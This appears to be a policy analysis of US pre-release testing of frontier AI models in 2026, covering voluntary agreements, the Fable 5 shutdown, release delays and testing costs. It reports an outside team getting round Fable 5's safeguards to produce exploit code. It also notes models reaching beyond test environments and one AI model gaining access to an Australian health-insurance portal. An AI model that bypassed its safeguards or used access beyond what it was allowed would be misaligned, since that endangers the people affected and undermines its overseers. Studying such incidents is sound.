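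Supporters of a permanent evaluator can point to how quickly tests go out of date. UK AISI expected the Zero Energy test to last much longer than it did, and replacing such tests takes skilled staff and months of work. Open-weight models are also catching up, and Haigh expects them to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, so someone will have to measure them too. More money would buy better tests, but it would not by itself let CAISI see how developers use their models internally.

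Supporters of required testing can justify delaying a model when testers find a serious danger. They cannot treat a pass as proof of safety, and Gottheimer's bill makes that mistake easy because a model that completes its review may look approved. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill depends less on the science of testing, since it requires the test but sets no pass mark. Either bill would need rules on how much computing testers use, which version they examine and how they count cheating, or two honest reviewers could reach opposite conclusions from the same runs. To prevent an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the testing requirement would have to apply as soon as a developer lets a powerful model act on its own, which may be months before the company sets a release date.

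## Whether companies accept testing without a requirement

Most leading American developers have agreed to give government officials access to their models before release, though no law requires it. Much less is publicly known about how complete that access is, and even less about whether a company will change or delay a product because of what testers find.

### Who has joined

The table sets out what the main developers had publicly done by early December 2026.

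| Developer | CAISI testing agreement | White House Accord | Public sign of using the June framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2024, since renegotiated | Signed | Altman said it had submitted GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic | August 2024, since renegotiated | Signed | Reviewed a draft; no submission known |
| Google | May 2026 | Signed | Reviewed a draft; no submission known |
| xAI | May 2026 | Signed | None known |
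| Microsoft | May 2026 | Did not sign | None known |
| Meta | Negotiating in June 2026; no signing known | Signed | Invited to an August briefing; no submission known |
| Nvidia | None known | Signed | None known |
| Amazon | None known | Did not sign | None known |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai | None known | Did not sign | None known; open-weight models reportedly fall outside it |

"None known" in the last column is weak evidence that a company did not take part, because companies do not have to say whether they did. In mid-October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know which models the framework covers, or whether a company that uses it may also share its model with foreign governments. OpenAI has been the most open about its intentions. Its head of countries, George Osborne, told CNBC in June that the company would sign up, according to Yellow's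 *OpenAI Agrees To Let The Government Test Its AI Before Release*.

In June, Meta was the only major US developer without an agreement to share its models for review, and officials were emailing it to press for one, according to a New York Times report relayed in The Straits Times' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*. Meta replied that it was working through the details and hoped to sign soon. 정's *앤트로픽 미토스 수출통제한 미 정부, 메타에도 AI 안전성 검증 요구* reports that a Commerce Department spokesman called the exchange routine and said that this is what CAISI does. Meta had released its Muse Spark model in April. A large developer could therefore release a leading model without a testing agreement, and nothing public suggests that the government punished it.

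The dates of the agreements also suggest that companies join under political pressure and stay after it eases. OpenAI and Anthropic joined while Biden's reporting requirement was in force, and they kept their agreements after Trump ended it in January 2025. No other leading developer announced an agreement for the next fifteen months, until Mythos had alarmed Washington. The sample is small, but it is the closest available comparison between periods of low and high pressure.

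Chinese developers are outside the scheme altogether. CAISI has tested several of their models, but only after their release. Smaller American developers are mostly outside as well. The companies named in press reports of the White House's 4 August briefing on the finished framework were Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (Khaleej Times, *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing*, 2026). The voluntary scheme covers most of the companies at the frontier today, but it would miss a newcomer that reached the frontier quickly, and it can't give early warning of a foreign model.

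### How much access they give

A company can agree to voluntary testing and still give testers only three days before launch with a model that refuses the requests they need to test. NIST says developers "frequently" supply models with reduced safeguards, which implies that they sometimes do not. NIST has not said how often this happens or which companies are involved.

Anthropic has given the fullest account of access of any developer. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company worked with the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations for thousands of hours in total to attack the safeguards of its Fable 5 model before launching it in June 2026. Anthropic did not say how many of those hours were the government's.

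Three weeks later, Anthropic promised more in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It said it would give designated agencies "expanded early access" to its models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to work beside government evaluators, and reserve computing power for government tests. It also promised to tell officials about significant jailbreaks and give them the new safeguards it built in response, so they could test those too. These commitments are useful because testers who have to guess how a filter works waste much of a short review. But they apply only to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and the post does not say who decides which models qualify. If Anthropic decides, it could in good faith mistake a significant advance for a minor update.

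Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Commerce Secretary Lutnick on Wednesday 24 June, two days before OpenAI launched it. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" the model (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI had shown the White House what the model could do. Still, if Lutnick needed that assurance so close to launch, the testing had probably not followed a settled schedule.

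In his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could in principle see a model while the company is still training it or using it internally, whereas a review just before release comes too late for that. This earlier access would address the timing problem that the Hugging Face attack exposed.

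The pledges let the companies decide the difficult terms, though. An evaluator working inside a company depends on it for office space, system access and permission to publish. The arrangement would be shown to work if an evaluator published a finding that the company wanted to keep quiet, and the company let the arrangement continue despite being free to end it immediately.

### Keeping and revising promises

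*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) uses a detailed rubric to score 16 signatories on the eight White House commitments of 2023, based on what the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights against theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

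Those figures measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that guards its weights very well might publish nothing about how, because the details could help thieves, while a company with careless security could score well by publishing a good report. The study does show that, for many of the promises, an outsider could not tell whether the company had kept them. It predates the 2026 arrangements, and nobody outside government could score the June framework in the same way because neither the rules nor the list of participants is public.

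Meta has since promised to publish Safety & Preparedness Reports that cover its risk assessments, test results, reasons for releasing a model, and the shortcomings of its evaluations. These reports would make a later scoring exercise much more informative, but Meta would still choose and grade its own tests.

Companies can also change their promises. Anthropic had long said that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its main safety commitments, and Semafor reported that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone may give the lead to a careless one. But hardly any company has a significant lead in a close race, so nearly any company could use the same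 argument to excuse itself from nearly any burdensome promise.

The February revision was a poor guide to what Anthropic did next. Less than two months later, the company held back Mythos Preview from general sale, at some cost to itself. Companies can be more or less cautious than their written commitments, so the revision doesn't prove that Anthropic had stopped caring, nor does the April decision prove that the written promise was unnecessary. It was also easy to be careful in April, because Anthropic believed it was ahead.

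Companies also disclose incidents without a general duty to do so. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* noted that three of the Accord's six signatories (Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI) had disclosed, before signing, cases in which their models reached beyond a test environment. Nobody knows whether the other three had no incidents, did not look for them, or did not report them.

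Voluntary disclosure can also be slow. In June 2026 an AI model gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company behind the model knew of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later and more than two months after the access. No general duty required the company to report it, which counts in favour of the voluntary approach. The 72-hour deadline in the FRONTIER Act would have been much shorter, but a report under that bill would go to the US Commerce Department, and Australia would have had to rely on officials there to pass it on.

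### Why Fable 5 went offline

The government's treatment of Fable 5 is the main reason to doubt that the scheme is voluntary in practice. Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the executive order. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work.

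On 12 June, the government sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from accessing either model. The ban included Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

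Amazon researchers triggered the directive by reporting a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify some software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic said at the time that the directive gave no specific details of the government's concern.

Anthropic then checked what an attacker could gain from the bypass, and reported that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also tested eight other models on the exploit demonstration, and all of them could produce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, an attacker gained almost nothing from the bypass.

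Anthropic later proposed scoring any jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many different harmful tasks it unlocks, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first criterion and low on the second. No agreed scale of this kind existed when officials acted. A government that learns someone has beaten the safeguards on one of the world's best hacking models may reasonably choose to be cautious if it can't tell a minor bypass from a major one.

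The public account of the bypass comes mostly from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play it down. The claim that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong" also comes from the company's own post.

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. MeriTalk reported that the decision to lift the controls came after the company agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more with the government. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" fits poorly with an order issued four weeks earlier, which disclaimed any preclearance requirement.

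Anthropic did change its product in response to a safety finding, and the change made the product more annoying to use. But the government was keeping the product off the market at the time, so the episode doesn't show what Anthropic would have done with the same report and no directive.

It also weakens the case that cooperation earns goodwill. Anthropic had one of the two oldest testing agreements and had let the government attack Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but it still lost the model three days after the launch. Another developer might conclude that it should cooperate more closely, or that cooperation offers no protection and mainly gives officials more to worry about.

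### OpenAI's two-week wait

Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, wrote that the news about OpenAI showed the government was setting a policy for the industry rather than singling out one company. For the two weeks before that news, the Fable order could be seen as another part of the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly, but on 26 June it released the model as a limited preview at the government's request. The preview went to about 20 organisations that the government had approved, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI said it shared customers' names with officials, who gave feedback. In OpenAI's own tests, the model had not reached the company's highest level of cyber risk. It had found the beginnings of attacks on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but had not produced a working attack.

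Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that OpenAI described its restraint as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI also said it did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default". Altman called the request "bad news" in a post on X. Axios reported that on 8 July the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The model went on general sale the next day, according to the German broadcaster DW.

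Thirteen days passed between preview and general release. The developer held back its best product when officials asked, although no law or order required it to. In earlier cases of companies acting on government findings, such as OpenAI's repair of two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, the company would have wanted to make the changes anyway. Defenders of the voluntary approach can fairly claim the delayed release as a success.

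OpenAI agreed to the administration's request two weeks after the government took a competitor's best models off the market, so its agreement may not show that companies accept testing without a requirement. A source told Axios that the request reflected the model's "Mythos-like" capability and did not mean that the administration was taking a heavier hand. That may well be what officials intended, but it does not establish what OpenAI thought would happen if it refused.

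### What refusal might cost

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suspects that developers complied that summer because they calculated that resisting would cost more. Suppose Kestrel, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, would earn its developer $1 million a day, and officials ask for a 13-day delay. Complying would cost $13 million. Refusing would cost nothing unless the government responded with an 18-day shutdown like Fable 5's, which would cost $18 million.

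- If the shutdown costs only lost sales, it comes to $18 million. Refusing is then the cheaper gamble unless the developer thinks the chance of a shutdown is above 13/18, or about 72%.
- If a sudden shutdown would also drive away customers worth $50 million, it costs $68 million in all. Complying is then cheaper as soon as the chance of a shutdown passes 13/68, or about 19%.

A shutdown after launch hurts a company more than a delay beforehand, because customers have already built the model into their work. Even a fairly small perceived risk of a shutdown can therefore make a request for testing feel like an order, though officials may believe they have only asked.

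Export controls and federal contracts are both sources of that perceived risk. In the dispute that led the Pentagon to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, the company had also refused to allow domestic surveillance. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, points out that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified defence work the day after the government moved against Anthropic. The centre calls the testing framework "voluntary" in name only and regards the export controls as an implicit threat to every later frontier model. Conner wrote both this piece and the October article, so they are not independent sources.

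The complaint also comes from outside the left. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, said the country had had an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules since Mythos. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime" that repurposes existing legal powers. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) more mildly described the result as an ad hoc regulatory environment.

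The evidence does not quite support treating the Pentagon dispute as part of the testing scheme, as critics sometimes do. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, which had not refused a test, over how the military could use its models. If the government were punishing developers for staying out of testing, Meta would have been the obvious target in the spring of 2026, but it only received emails. By late June Trump had also told Axios that he no longer saw Anthropic as a security threat, according to 정. The public record does show that the government is willing to hurt an AI company badly, on short notice and for reasons it does not fully explain. That could frighten developers into joining the scheme even if no official ever linked such treatment to testing.

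Contracts give the government only limited influence over AI companies. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, has described American policy on military AI as "regulation by contract", in which the rules come from deals between the government and individual vendors instead of from statutes. A vendor can avoid such rules by declining the business, and companies with different bargaining power may end up with different rules for the same technology.

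Fear of later laws also gives developers a reason to accept testing. If every leading company submits its models, the industry can tell Congress that a mandate is unnecessary, but a single public refusal followed by a disaster would probably lead Congress to impose one. This motive should be stronger now that Democrats are about to control both chambers. It would weaken if the threat of legislation went away, and the current participation rate is weak evidence of how companies would behave then.

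The two companies with the longest record of cooperation do not argue for keeping the current arrangement permanently. OpenAI said in June that it was working with officials on a "repeatable process for future model releases". Anthropic wrote, when it got Fable 5 back, that the rules should be "codified in strong regulation and applied equally across frontier model developers". At the time of these statements, Anthropic had just lost 18 days of sales, and OpenAI was delaying a full launch with no firm date. The companies may also think such rules would give them an advantage over smaller rivals.

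Officials could remove some of that uncertainty without a new law. De Mooy notes that export rules have for decades published the thresholds that trigger them, such as the key length of encryption software, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. Officials could likewise publish a rough threshold for AI, based on computing power or capability, and keep the detailed benchmark classified. A developer would then know before launch whether to expect a request. It would still not know what happens to a company that refuses, because no leading developer has publicly refused.

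## What testing costs in time, money and competition

Opponents of a mandate say that frontier models go out of date so quickly that even a month's review is expensive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has measured how long each new leader stays on top of its Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Only four led for more than 60 days.

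A 30-day review, the standard period in Gottheimer's bill and the maximum access period in Trump's order, is about 61% of the typical seven-week lead. A review that the NSA extended to 60 days would last longer than the lead itself.

The count somewhat exaggerates how fast companies lose their position. Epoch treats any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even if it is within the margin of error. It also counts changes between models from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its o1 for the next 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months. Globaia, a website that plots Epoch's data, counts only 12 changes of leading company since GPT-4.

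### When every developer waits

Suppose Kestrel, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, is ready for sale on 1 May, and a better American model is ready seven weeks later. Kestrel's lead depends on which models have to wait for testing, and for how long.

| Reviews | Kestrel on sale | Rival on sale | Kestrel's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 May | 19 June | 49 days |
| 30 days for both | 31 May | 19 July | 49 days |
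| 30 days for Kestrel only | 31 May | 19 June | 19 days |
| 60 days for Kestrel, 30 for the rival | 30 June | 19 July | 19 days |
| 60 days for Kestrel only | 30 June | 19 June | None |

An equal delay moves both companies' dates by the same amount, so the lead doesn't change. The third row is closer to a voluntary scheme, in which a company that volunteers for a full review can lose most of its lead to one that refuses. In this respect, a mandate is better for careful developers than the current arrangement. The fourth row shows a risk in Gottheimer's bill, because an extension for one company reduces its lead as much as a one-sided review does. Developers should therefore care more about whether all reviews take the same time than about whether they take 20 or 30 days.

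If a company can keep training new models while it waits, the delay also does not build up from one model to the next. When every model arrives 30 days late, the tenth is 30 days late, not 300.

Some of the review can overlap with work the company has to do anyway. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a client note from the law firm Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advised developers to plan for an access period of up to 30 days and warned customers that new models might reach them later. If Kestrel's developer needs 20 days after training to set up servers and prepare the launch, a 30-day review that starts at the same time adds only ten days. The overlap shrinks if testers insist on a finished model or if they find something that needs fixing.

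### Rivals outside the rule

The United States cannot impose the same testing rules on developers outside the reach of American law, so a testing delay helps those developers compete with the ones it does regulate. How much it helps depends on how far behind the developers outside its reach are.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best models of any kind between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it measured the time since the best model of any kind was last not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag grows to six months if catching up requires an open-weight model to score strictly higher than the older model. The average gap in score was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

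A month's delay looks less serious when measured in points. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so 30 days is worth about 1.2 points, or roughly a seventh of the 8-point gap. The gap may be larger than either figure suggests, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading companies do not always release their best models.

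Estimates differ on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, the British institute found that recent open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

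The gap between countries is similar, since Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. Epoch AI's figures show that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The newest estimate is from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, which believes Chinese models are three to six months behind and that the gap could grow to nine (Ahmed, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 27 November 2026). Ahmed attributes the pressure on Chinese developers partly to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on another's output.

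Other measures make the gap look smaller. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. But a small percentage can represent months of work, as with Epoch's 8-point gap, which was only about 5% of the leading score. Kimi K3 also beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), although the model never ran an attacker's code on ExploitBench. A company that sells website tools may already face a Chinese competitor with no lag, while the lag that matters for national security is still several months.

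David Sacks argued against delay by saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts," as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. But his argument sets no lead at which delay would become acceptable. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough for the country to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. If no lead is ever large enough, the argument would rule out a one-day review as well as a 60-day one.

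The newsletter ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that release delays probably would not shrink the American lead, because Chinese developers learn from American models' output and copy methods that American companies have already proved. It estimates that China is six or seven months behind with this help and would be 13 or 14 months behind without it. If American companies release a model a month later, Chinese companies also have to wait a month longer to learn from it.

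I find this persuasive about research and less so about sales.

ChinaTalk's estimate concerns the best models each side has in its laboratories, but customers choose between the models on sale, and the American ones would be a month older. Even so, ChinaTalk argues that the revenue American companies lost would not necessarily go to Chinese ones. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic make.

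### The price of a test

The computing for a test can be very cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy had a median cost of $168, so a dozen attempts would cost about $2,000. Most of the expense is paying the people who build the tests and interpret the results.

By May 2026, 21 months after signing its first agreements, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. If its budget was $10 million a year throughout, it spent about $17.5 million in that time, or less than $440,000 per evaluation. This is a rough estimate, because it includes the office's spending on other work and excludes the cost of specialists from other agencies and the developers' own staff.

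The FRONTIER Act's size tiers give some revenues to compare it with.

- A "very large" developer has earned more than $5 billion in three years, or about $1.7 billion a year. An evaluation at $440,000 would cost it less than 0.03% of a year's revenue.
- A "large" developer may have earned as little as $50 million in three years, or about $17 million a year. The same evaluation would cost it 2.6% of a year's revenue. But a company in this tier has also spent at least $1 billion on AI, so the evaluation would add less than 0.05% to its spending.

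A developer also has to pay its own people. Levi and colleagues mention security clearances, staff to deal with classified evaluations, and procedures to protect trade secrets. Anthropic said that outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. If a company's engineers spent 5,000 hours helping such testers, at $300 an hour, it would cost $1.5 million. Both numbers are assumptions, but they would have to be too low by a factor of ten before the cost mattered to a company with billions in revenue.

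Audits are harder to price. Keith reported that Schruers, speaking at the December panel on preemption, said lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own plan mostly through documents and interviews, but judging whether the plan is good enough costs more because it requires technical staff and access to the models.

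Delay is usually the largest expense. Suppose Kestrel would earn $1 million a day for a year, and a review delays its release by 30 days. If its successor still arrives on the original date, the company loses 30 days of sales, or $30 million, minus whatever customers spend on its older model during the delay. If the successor is also 30 days late, Kestrel still sells for a full year, and the company receives the same $365 million a month later. At an annual interest rate of 10%, that costs about $3 million.

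Either sum is several times the price of the evaluation. So although the industry complains about the cost of oversight, a developer would be better off financially if it paid for extra government testers who shortened the review by even a few days.

### What the $600 billion measures

*$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (CCIA, 2025) estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, the largest figure in the debate. S&P Global (2025) reported it as the effect of a ten-year pause on state rules.

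The smaller part, $39 billion, comes from cheaper government contracts. CCIA expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years. It cites its own research that workers who use AI are 15% more productive, and assumes that uniform rules would raise AI adoption by 20%. 20% of 15% is 3%, and 3% of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion.

The other $561 billion is tax revenue. CCIA starts from a forecast by Penn Wharton, a budget research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. It then assumes the government collects 17.3% of the extra income. The arithmetic is sound, but CCIA attributes all the forecast growth from AI to preemption, which assumes AI would add nothing to GDP if states kept their laws.

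For contracts, CCIA instead assumed that uniform rules would raise adoption by only a fifth. Applying the same increase to the tax estimate gives about $112 billion and brings the total to about $151 billion, a quarter of the published figure. Even this lower total relies on the 20% increase, for which CCIA offers no measurement. In a separate estimate, CCIA's chief economist, Wagener, put the benefit at up to $269 billion, with larger savings on contracts and much smaller tax gains.

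These figures cover conflicts among state laws on every kind of AI, not the cost of testing. A federal testing mandate would be one rule for a few developers, and Congress could pass it with or without preempting state laws. If Congress did both, CCIA's supposed savings would remain, and testing would add a separate cost, probably tiny by comparison.

### Who falls above the threshold

A threshold of 10^26 operations spares nearly all small firms because that much computing is expensive. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 70 million hours to reach it. At $2 an hour, that would cost roughly $140 million. Newer chips do the same work for less money, so the threshold will gradually cover smaller companies unless someone raises it. The FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary do so.

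The threshold is much worse for identifying capable models. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of some of these models but labels several of the estimates speculative.

| Model | Estimated operations | Above 10^26? | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5.0 × 10^26 | Yes | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 6.6 × 10^25 | No | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | No | 149.7 |

GPT-5 led the index for 61 days in 2025, yet by this estimate a 10^26 threshold would have missed it. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with about a fiftieth of the computing. A lower threshold would catch more of the capable models, but it would also cover more small companies.

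They could add a test of revenue or spending, as the FRONTIER Act does for its stricter duties, but this would also leave a gap. A well-funded laboratory with no product could spend $2 billion on a dangerous model and still fall into the lowest tier because it has no sales. A cheap capability test, like the classified one in Trump's order, measures danger more directly but is less predictable.

Mandates can still protect incumbents above the threshold. The company that leads when a law takes effect keeps its lead for up to a month longer, because its challenger has to wait. It gains this only once, since it faces the same wait when it wants to retake the lead. Experience gives incumbents a more lasting advantage, because a company that has been through ten reviews already has staff with clearances and knows what the testers want, while a newcomer has to start from scratch with its first model.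 Levi and colleagues warn that companies that stay out of the voluntary scheme may have more trouble winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners.

### Open-weight releases

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, suspects that American companies' worries about open-weight models are partly commercial. In Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), he argued that the companies' chief executives would have little reason to lobby against these models unless they saw them as a serious competitive threat. Krikorian is not neutral either, since Mozilla has long promoted open software.

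Developers have fewer ways to fix a problem that a review finds in an open-weight model. If the NSA finds that Kestrel can attack a power grid, its developer can put a filter on its own servers, but people who run the model on their own computers can leave the filter out. The developer would have to remove the skill through training, which may not last, or keep the weights private. A review of an open-weight model is therefore more likely to end in a refusal. It is also more valuable if it finds something, since nobody can recall the weights after release.

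Gottheimer's bill would also require a new review for a substantially modified model, and thousands of people may modify an open one. If each of them counts as a developer, a student who retrains Kestrel over a weekend might have to submit the new version to the NSA, but if none of them does, the review will miss versions retrained to stop refusing harmful requests. Congress could require the original developer to test how easily others can undo its safeguards, since that developer is best able to do so.

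The rule would delay the release of American open-weight models, while American companies could still download Chinese weights the day they appeared. This would favour Chinese suppliers more directly among customers who want to run a model themselves than in the market for closed models.

### How many models, and how fast

The number of reviews depends on how a rule counts models. Epoch AI's list contains at least 15 models that American companies released between January and mid-June 2026, counting each "Pro" version and its base model as one. Without the small versions, there were 11. At that pace, companies would release about 24 such models a year.

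The average number of models under review at once is the number reviewed each year multiplied by the length of a review in years. For 24 models a year and 30-day reviews, that is 24 × 30/365, or about two.

| Rule covers | Models a year | Under review at once, 30 days | Under review at once, 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only models that take the lead on Epoch's index | 7 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Main models from American developers | 24 | 2 | 4 |
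| Small versions as well | 33 | 2.7 | 5.4 |

These are guesses about scope, because the bills do not use Epoch's list. Trump's order covers only models that pass its hacking threshold, so the number of models it covers should be closer to the first row. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would cover every model above 10^26 operations. Cantwell's continuous testing would also include every covered model already in use, so the work would grow each year even if the number of releases did not.

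Averages also hide busy periods. In April 2026, Meta, Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI each released a main model within a 16-day period. If each had submitted its model 30 days before release, all four would have been under review at once for about two weeks. Such a queue would be a safety problem under Gottheimer's bill, which lets models be released when the review time runs out, and would delay releases under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

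CAISI can evaluate models quickly. It published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro a week after the model's release, and its assessment of GLM-5.2 took about three weeks. Its 40 evaluations in 21 months come to about 23 a year, almost exactly the number of main models. But quick evaluations can be less precise. The assessment of Kimi K3 also took a week, and NIST notes that the model's hacking score has a wider margin of error than the others because it came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

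The government could therefore probably give every main model a short test in time. With its present staff, CAISI could not give each one the testing that GLM-5.2 received, plus a search for rare misbehaviour and a biology study. A sensible rule would screen every model quickly and hold only the worrying ones for the full period. That would also avoid long delays to routine updates. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 only six weeks after Opus 4.7, and a full review of each would have meant long waits for modest improvements.

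### What it costs not to test

A fair comparison should account for delays that may occur even without government testing. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but held it back from general sale. The public first got a model of that class when Fable 5 came out on 9 June. That 63-day wait was longer than the longest review in Gottheimer's bill, and no law required it. The 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 and the 18-day shutdown of Fable 5 also held back sales.

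A testing mandate would add little delay for models that companies hold back anyway, and a predictable review might have cost Anthropic less than a shutdown after launch. But most releases fit neither case, so a mandate would mainly delay ordinary models, in which a review is least likely to find anything.

The benefits of testing depend on preventing disasters that have not happened. If reviews caused losses of $30 million per model on 24 models a year, the annual total would be $720 million. Reviews would then pay for themselves if they prevented one $10 billion disaster every 14 years. At the lower estimate of $3 million per model, they would need to prevent one every 139 years. Nobody knows which frequency is realistic, or what share of such disasters testing would prevent.

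Supporters of testing should not claim that a mandate would prevent all the damage AI might do. CCIA makes a similar mistake when it credits preemption with all the growth AI might bring. An American review would not, for instance, have stopped GLM-5.3 from turning security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. Epoch AI found that the model could do this for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

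That finding also implies a drawback to delay, because a small hospital that is not a trusted partner must wait for the public release before it can use the best American models to find such flaws first.

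## Who should do the testing

A fast, predictable review does little good if the reviewers lack the skill to find a danger or work for someone who doesn't want to know about it. People who want outside testing of the most capable models have proposed five kinds of tester: a civilian office such as CAISI, an intelligence agency (the NSA), the Energy Department's laboratories, private auditors, and an industry body that would police its own members, like the one American stockbrokers have.

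The table is a rough comparison as of early December 2026. Independence from politics here means how hard it would be for a president or his staff to change a result or replace the person responsible for it.

| | Expertise | Access to secrets | Independence from companies | Independence from politics | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Strong on models; borrows weapons experts | Through other agencies | Fairly high, but it needs developers' consent | Low | Some published tests, mostly of Chinese models |
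| NSA | Excellent on hacking, much less on biology | Very high | Fairly high, but it also uses the models | Low | Very low |
| Energy laboratories | Excellent on nuclear weapons, strong on computing | Very high | Moderate, since they work with developers | Moderate | Low on weapons work |
| Private auditors | Uneven and scarce | Low without clearances | Low if the company chooses and pays | High | Depends on the contract |
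| Industry body | High if members lend staff | Low | Low | Fairly high | Depends on its rules |

None of the five does well in every column. The organisations that hold the most secrets publish the least, and the people who understand frontier models best have often worked for the companies that make them. CAISI lost a director over such ties in April 2026.

### Four days at CAISI

The Commerce Department had chosen Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the office. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that the administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cited a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign once the White House realised where he had worked. At the time, the government and Anthropic were in court over the Pentagon dispute.

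The administration gave a milder account. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Mitchell (2026) wrote in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department picked Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, while Burns was still being hired, so by this account Burns never fully took office.

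Fall resigned three months later, on 20 July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official then said everyone had understood from the start that his appointment was interim. The department's statement in April had called him "the next Director" and promised scientific leadership. The passage that Mitchell quoted from it did not mention an interim role. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has been CAISI's acting director since Fall resigned.

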